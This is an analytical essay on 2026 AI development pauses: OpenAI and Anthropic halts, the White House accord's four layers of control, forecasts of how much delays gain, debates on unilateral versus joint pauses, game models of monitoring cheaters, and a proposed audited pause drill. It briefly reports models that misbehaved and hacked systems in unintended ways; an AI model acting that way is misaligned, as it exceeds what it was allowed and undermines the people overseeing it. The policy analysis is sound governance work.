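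Basu gives another reason for caution about OpenAI's procedures, a 29 September report in *The New York Times* that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first break-ins. A fast shutdown system is of little use if the people with authority to order a halt discount the warnings. OpenAI announced several new products the same day as the report, in the middle of the pause, which shows that the pause was so narrow that customers would hardly have noticed it.

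### What the White House accord asks of its signatories

Also on 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had decided that federal agencies should use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general.) The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

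- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

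The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

The accord is not legally binding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments, and Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no regulator and no penalty. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to slow down or to stop training when a control fails. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Those meetings may prove the most useful part, because competitors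 now have a politically approved reason to talk and could develop a shared standard for when to halt. However, the accord does not exempt them from competition law.

Basu notes that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. So a mandatory version of the accord does not look close.

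*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the accord as support across the industry for steps similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally and sees what managers choose to show, whereas an embedded evaluator is meant to be there when something goes wrong.

Amodei also welcomes the steps the White House took to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around the time of a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline is the only measure put in place that autumn that involves China, the country whose progress American developers most often cite as a reason not to slow down. It could help in a later crisis, because a government that learns of an accident early has more time to propose a joint halt. But it works only if each side chooses to report, and neither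 can tell from silence whether the other has had no accidents or is hiding one.

The pauses don't deserve credit for the accord or the hotline. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, and the same failures had led to the pauses. The hotline came from diplomacy between two governments that hadn't paused anything.

### The November delay

After OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses, a popular AI commentator known as Roon asked the industry to act before an accident next time, rather than after one. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the first to meet that request. Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining is the long first stage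 in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continues.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The wait addresses Amodei's first worry, since a company that immediately uses each model to build the next may move too fast for its safety staff to keep up.

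The essay also proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. By then evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. Yet Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

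### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long the November delay, six weeks without pretraining, postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model understates the effect slightly. That is between one and two hours for each day without pretraining.

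The figure is so small mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and apply what they have found once the training run begins. Other developers also keep working.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods, because these slow the research itself.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
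|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The longer wait also depends on generous assumptions, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, it is well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress, and hence an agreement with China. He also thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious.

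Even if a delay stops so little research that it gains almost no time, it could still build capacity through what people learn and set up during it. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide which work the delay covers, and somebody will have to decide in January whether security has improved enough to begin that work. The embedded evaluators can compare what the company announced with what it did, which no outsider seems to have done in the summer. Lifland similarly values the 14-day wait partly as practice in this way of pacing.

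The delay is weaker as a signal to rivals because Anthropic gave up so little, only two or three days of progress if the AI Futures Project is right. Accepting that loss is little evidence of how the company would behave if restraint meant losing its lead for a year. The short recombinant DNA pause had the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

The estimate may leave out commercial costs. A company that holds back new models while its rivals release theirs could lose customers, and it has to explain the decision to investors shortly before a share sale. Rivals may therefore learn more about Anthropic's resolve from the release pause than from the training delay.

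### Who should set the pace

Many critics accept that AI development should slow but object to companies deciding how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but complains that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them all when they become inconvenient. Karpf thinks existing regulators could already do more, citing Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

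Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators at an AI company would depend on its goodwill for access. If they earn much less than the company's engineers, they will be tempted to apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company is probably paying them. Karpf likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR understaffed and insufficiently independent, and thinks Anthropic could take away any power it has.

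This criticism seems right about current evaluators. They can still be useful, because a company that expelled them would draw attention to whatever they had been examining. But that protection is weakest in a real race, when a company might decide the bad publicity is worth it.

The charge that slowing serves incumbents has force against Amodei's second step, because a common speed limit would tend to preserve the existing order, and Karpf considers Anthropic to be winning. Amodei says almost as much when he argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The charge has very little force against the November delay, because a company that delays alone gives ground to its competitors. It is a reason to have somebody other than the leader write common limits, but not a reason to reject them, since a rule can benefit the leader and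 still reduce the danger.

Amodei has moved some way towards his critics on that. In his November essay, he asks for federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both requests. But he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects to the company's theory that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, because it has to race towards more powerful AI to do so.

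Some evidence supports the theory. Altman promised to copy the embedded evaluators within days, and rivals have reason to imitate a practice that attracts recruits. Such competition spreads measures that are cheap or popular with staff. It is much less likely to spread a long halt, which would badly hurt a company unless its rivals stopped too.

### The five questions

The oldest of these halts began only a few months ago, so any verdict on whether rules or bodies last is provisional. In early December OpenAI had monitoring, a shutdown system, safety cases and staged reviews, and Anthropic had evaluators and a blocking system. Either company can drop its own measures without asking anybody. More parties are involved in the accord and the hotline, but they commit to less. The government replaced one of the gain-of-function policies just before it was due to take effect, which is a warning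 that these measures may not last either.

Outsiders would have had little chance of detecting a breach of the summer pauses. Embedded evaluators should make a breach easier to detect at Anthropic, provided they are allowed to publish what they find. Training runs at the other signatories are still as hard to observe as before.

Nobody is known to have broken an announced pause, so the response to a breach is untested. The companies responded to the accidents within weeks, but each judged its own conduct. Under the accord, a signatory that ignored all four layers would face embarrassment at most.

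It is difficult to tell how much the rival AI companies trust each other. Their heads agreed in public and then signed the same document, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023. Their behaviour gives less reason for confidence, because no company has yet held back because it trusted another's promise. There is also no baseline survey of trust among their staff, although the more than 1,100 who asked for a shared mechanism would be easy to find.

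None of these mechanisms has been applied to a new kind of risk. The closest case is OpenAI's second halt, which came five weeks after the company first stopped because of misbehaving models and was for much the same reason.

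## Rehearsing AI restraint: the case for and against practice pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work in 2026 after accidents or to improve security. In a practice pause, developers would instead stop when nothing was wrong, to learn whether they could and to prepare to stop faster in an emergency.

### The argument for practice

The case rests on four premises:

1. Developers or governments may need to restrain AI at short notice.
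2. Restraint depends on procedures and trust, and both take time to develop.
3. People develop them by using them.
4. An early pause can be short and limited enough to cost little.

If all four hold, a practice pause is worth having even while current models pose little danger, because it would help in a later emergency. Experience in biology only partly supports the claim that practicing restraint builds the capacity for it. One short pause led to a lasting review system for recombinant DNA, while repeated halts to gain-of-function research seem to have reduced trust.

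Few people defend the whole argument. The post *AI pause the case for ASAP* comes closest, warning against attempting a vital action for the first time when it matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply the idea to one procedure, audited disclosure of how companies use their computing power. They think regulators could write later rules faster if companies had "already built and stress-tested" that procedure.

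Carlsmith uses the phrase "building the brakes" to mean gaining the option to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, rather than practicing a slowdown. Governments could do much of that by tracking chips and passing laws, without stopping anyone's AI development. *The Closing Window* also argues only for keeping the option open, and its author, Peter Barnett, notes that his recommendations do not amount to a halt.

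Carlsmith gives a reason to think practice could help. He imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expected the other country to rush, you would rush too, because that would lower the risk from 60% to 50% and leave you in charge. But if you expected it to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which a leader who assumes the rival will race helps make that true. A practice pause that both sides kept could weaken that assumption. It would not stop a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary, because Carlsmith says such a player would race whatever the others did.

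He also quantifies the risk of delay. An average person has roughly a 0.75% chance of dying in any year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a practice pause that delayed it by two weeks would add about 0.03 percentage points to the average person's risk of death and 0.004 to the risk of existential catastrophe. If there is a one-in-ten chance that avoiding an AI catastrophe will depend on a quick joint halt, the practice would offset even the larger of these added risks by making that halt 0.3 percentage points more likely to succeed.

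A drill could plausibly meet that low threshold, but the calculation leaves out lost revenue and lost ground to rivals, which companies would think of first. It also counts a botched drill as having no effect, when it could persuade people that restraint doesn't work.

### Why waiting could make a pause harder

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting to pause until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. By then AI would be worth so much money that the industry would fight any halt. An AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up research on more powerful AI, and probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. If one person with a good model could do the work of a team of PhDs, inspectors would find secret research much harder to catch.

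Dickens also doubts that developers could judge the risk fairly. Stopping would guarantee a company a loss, while continuing would only risk a catastrophe, so executives would be under pressure to believe whatever let them continue. His main counterargument is that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it more if it took people's jobs, which might create enough political will to outweigh the financial incentive to continue.

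He wants a real pause as soon as possible, so any practice would be a by-product. His argument could also count against practice. If a later pause would be much harder than an early one, succeeding at the early one may not prepare anyone for it. In Camerer and Knez's experiments, students carried cooperation over from one game to another only when the games looked alike, and a company may not see much similarity between a quiet two-week pause and giving up the most profitable product in its history.

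### Controls that cannot be recovered

Two models describe how the capacity for restraint could decay. In Barnett's *The Closing Window*, it decays while nobody is pausing. He considers one form of restraint, in which states forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather most AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would get round the limit. He lists fifteen developments that could make this unworkable and rates how hard each would be to undo.

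He considers four of them reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and a lack of credible enforcement. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to unrecorded locations. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of more efficient training methods, because researchers can't unlearn them. Estimates of how much these methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

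The creation of a catastrophically dangerous model is another development on that list. Training the model might take tens of thousands of chips, but a few chips could run it. Its developer could promise to delete it, but the files are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks there may be no clear sign before a point of no return, so he wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring methods now.

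Practice would help mainly with the problems Barnett calls reversible. A drill might make inspections more acceptable or a threat to respond more credible, but it would not recover a smuggled chip or an efficient algorithm. If officials have time for only one, Barnett's list is a reason to track chips rather than rehearse halts.

### An agreement with a clock

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a capacity for restraint that decays during a pause. In the paper's scenario, two countries stop making their AI more capable when one is six months behind the other. Before the pause, the follower advanced partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between them doesn't change, but the later the follower starts cheating, the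 faster it can close that gap.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The last two columns come from a game. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1. Inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance that they miss a cheat for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

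2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)), or *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The time available to catch a cheat must therefore be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

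The mechanism is more convincing than the date, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. He also assumes that every finding is true and that the leader's chance to cheat does not grow with its computing power. If that chance does grow, the agreement can last only until month 12.4 in one version. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit is month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at that monitoring cost.

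He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Deterring cheating in this model also doesn't guarantee safety, because with just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Racing remains a stable outcome too, so countries may not reach an agreement even if one would work.

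Gan does not discuss rehearsal, but his results suggest what to rehearse. The limit of 18.9 months assumes that a country can restart as soon as it learns of a breach. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls to 14.8 months, and if it takes two, to 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Drills could plausibly shorten the restart delay and cut the cost of monitoring. Participants should therefore practise restarting as seriously as stopping, since the threat to restart deters cheating. In this model, they could also remove the limit by freezing the growth of computing power during the pause.

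### Pausing alone or together

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute over whether a company should ever stop AI development on its own. His essay *Against SURA* criticised a position he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the position holds that companies worried about safety must stop whether or not others do, that their employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals keep racing.

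Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks the best remaining hope is for the more careful companies to be ahead at the critical moment, because if they have dropped out, the least careful will decide how the most powerful systems are built. Mowshowitz considers the uncertainty about a worldwide pause Alexander's strongest point, but expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help on balance even without one.

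In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the fallback plan, in which the careful companies widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and work on safety until the others have almost caught up. He objects that everyone in a race can think of themselves as the good side, so the plan would be harmful if everybody followed it.

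The joint pause is the part of the fallback that matters for the practice argument. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander calls a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second choice, after one that includes governments, and accepts that the companies might fail to arrange it. His strategy gives them a reason to rehearse, because companies that had never held a joint pause would have to agree on one at the most dangerous and profitable moment in the industry's history.

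In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says he thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of unilateral pausing. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to safety research and products. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. If the others did not follow, it would resume training. This plan would limit the loss from a failed attempt and show the public who had refused to join.

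Alexander thinks a company would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others do too. Irving replies that keeping such a promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving is probably right, but his own plan has the same problem later, when the company must decide whether enough others have followed. If a rival announced a partial pause under its own definition, people could argue for months over whether it counted. Irving is also proposing a real pause meant to start a larger one, although the company would still get practice if the attempt failed.

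The AI researcher David Krueger, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, doesn't want anyone to pause alone. He wants company leaders to agree on a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour a national policy closer to Irving's plan. If talks with China failed after an American pause, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

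*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that avoids the problem of ambiguous evidence. In one of the scheme's four versions, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. The auditor announces any failure, so developers don't have to guess what their rivals are doing. The paper calls the scheme promising, though competition law remains an obstacle.

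### Objections

Amodei has asked, in effect, what anyone would have done with a pause in 2023. In the forum debate around *AI pause will likely backfire*, one writer proposed a stricter test, under which a pause is useful only if people use it to create rules and institutions that reduce risk afterwards. But companies can write rules and hire auditors without stopping anything. They need a halt only to learn what they can't learn by planning, such as how long stopping takes, what breaks, whether staff obey, and whether an outsider can confirm the halt. A practice pause should last only long enough to learn these things.

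Critics of early pauses also fear that careful companies would lose ground to rivals by pausing, leaving them less time to spend on safety when the danger was greatest. Progress might also speed up after a pause, as developers used the chips and ideas they had accumulated, giving society less time to adapt. These are strong objections to a long pause by one company or country. A joint two-week pause would barely reduce anyone's lead, but only if it ended on time and the main rivals took part.

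The opposite worry is that developers would never resume. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on an investment boom, and that a pause would probably end the boom for a long time. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. OpenAI restarted on schedule after its short halts, so a brief stop need not frighten investors away, but this is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

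Deciding which work to pause is also hard. Training a model to find security holes could make it both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would pause any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition". Their broad rule is harder to evade but could halt useful safety research. Under a narrow rule, a company could comply by pausing work it had no plans to do. A drill would reveal the disputed cases, though the answers might be out of date within a year.

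A pause that turns out to have been unnecessary could also make the next warning less credible, as the calculation in the theory section showed. Organisers can avoid most of this damage by saying openly that the pause is a drill. Fire drills don't make people distrust fire alarms, because nobody claims there is a fire. But saying so also makes the result less informative, because people who know that the stop will end in ten days may cooperate more willingly than they would in an open-ended emergency.

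A company could also use a drill to appear restrained without slowing down much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is like slowing to 85. He is right that such small steps barely reduce the present danger. A company that presented a drill as restraint would deserve the same criticism, so the organisers should publish how little time the drill gained.

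### What carries over from the earlier cases

Like early recombinant DNA research, AI has a small number of leading actors. Six companies signed the White House accord, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

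Researchers at rival AI companies also share some professional norms, as their joint open letter showed. Any monitoring system benefits from people who might refuse to break an agreed pause or might report a breach. But biologists' work was easier to monitor because they wanted to publish it, whereas an AI company can use a new training method for months without telling anyone. Insiders may also keep quiet even when they disapprove, as scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans did.

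AI companies face greater commercial pressure than the scientists of 1974, who kept their salaries and grants while they waited. The companies have investors to satisfy and enormous data centres to pay for. They also have no common funder. The nearest equivalent may be the few organisations that control the supply of advanced chips.

Military rivalry rules out the informal trust the biologists relied on. Nuclear arms control is the better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in the START treaties despite deep distrust. Gan cites an American assessment of START that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a breach matters, and responding in time. AI drills could test all three, though inspectors in an AI pause would have to look inside data centres that may also be used for military work.

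AI also develops much faster. The biologists held their decisive meeting on the safety of their laboratory bacterium more than two years after their pause ended, and the delay itself had not increased the danger. During an AI pause, computing power keeps growing unless the agreement limits that too, so a committee that needs months to interpret a rule would be of little use.

### Four forms of rehearsal

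| Form | What it can test | Main cost | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise, in which officials and executives talk through an imagined emergency | Who has authority, whom they call, where the plans conflict | A few days of senior people's time | Whether anyone would obey, and whether the machines stop |
| Halt order tested inside one company | Speed of stopping and restarting, technical faults | Some interrupted training | Whether rivals would stop too |
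| Coordinated short pause | Joint timing, outside checks, disputes over scope | Days of research at every participant, plus legal risk | Behaviour when the stakes are high |
| Audited compute disclosure | Whether outsiders can see what a company's chips are doing | Record-keeping and some loss of secrecy | Willingness to stop |

Tabletop exercises are cheap enough to repeat often, and they can expose unforeseen faults before a crisis. In the simulated geoengineering negotiations that ARIA described, for example, participants often overlooked the scientific experts. But people may take risks in an exercise that they would not take with real money.

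Testing OpenAI's shutdown system on a job that somebody badly wants to finish would reveal more than testing it on one that nobody needs, because the likely failure is that the manager responsible for ordering the shutdown won't do it.

Larsen and Dean propose compute disclosure, which involves no pause. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers, and only 4% on other research, which includes safety. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Amodei has conceded the need for outside scrutiny, admitting that in its safety reports Anthropic is "still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

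The same records would allow a slowdown without a halt. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Disclosure should come before a coordinated pause, because without it participants could not confirm that the others had stopped. It is also the only one of these forms that is useful every day, and the biosafety committees that lasted were the ones with routine work.

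### A worked example

Suppose three American developers agree to hold a ten-day drill with one outside auditor. Before they start, they ask competition authorities to approve the plan. They also agree to send their records to the auditor, not to each other.

**Trigger.** The public knows the three-month period in which a drill will take place, but only the auditor knows the date. On that day the auditor tells all three companies that an imaginary model at one of them has failed a test of its ability to automate AI research. All three must then pause, as in *Coordinated Pausing*.

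In the drill, each company has 24 hours to stop all training and experiments that use more than 1,000 chips and aim to make models more capable. Customer services, security work and safety research continue. If capabilities work normally uses 64% of a company's computing power, and 6 percentage points of that go to experiments below the threshold, the share should fall to 6%. The company can use the freed chips to serve customers, which lowers the cost of the drill. The auditor rules on disputed projects within 12 hours and keeps a list of them.

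To verify the pause, the auditor compares the companies' job records with their electricity use and inspects a random sample of jobs. Outside testers have also hidden 30 harmless training jobs among the customer traffic, ten at each company, to imitate cheating. If the auditor finds 15 of them, the chance of detecting a breach is about one half. In the repeated game in the theory section, players would then need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep a pause. If the auditor finds 24 in a later drill, the minimum would fall to 0.56. Thirty jobs is a small sample, so finding 15 would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 31% to 69%. The auditor should publish the detection rate but not the disguises that worked.

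Work resumes automatically after ten days, and no one can extend the drill. If the auditor reports that a company has not stopped after 48 hours, the others may resume at once. Any company may restart a job immediately if stopping it has created a hazard, but it must tell the auditor within an hour. The auditor times both the halt and the restart.

**Success.** The participants choose their measures beforehand, so that nobody can declare victory afterwards whatever happens:

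- the hours each company takes to stop and to return to normal;
- the share of hidden jobs that the auditor finds;
- the number of disputes over scope and the time taken to settle them;
- the change in how far staff trust the other companies to keep a pause, compared with the change at a developer that did not take part;
- whether all three agree to a second drill within a year, and whether it goes faster.

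The second drill best tests the argument that practice builds capacity for restraint. If the companies take 20 hours to stop in the first drill and 6 in the second, they have learned something. The first drill may have reduced goodwill if one of them refuses to take part again. The auditor could make the second drill harder by calling it just before a major product release, when stopping would be expensive.

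Even two successful drills would show only that three companies in one country can stop briefly when they know the danger is imaginary. A Chinese developer would have no reason to trust an American auditor, and the American companies would hesitate to stop for long without China. The two governments could start with something much smaller, such as scheduled test messages on their planned incident hotline, with a time limit for the reply.
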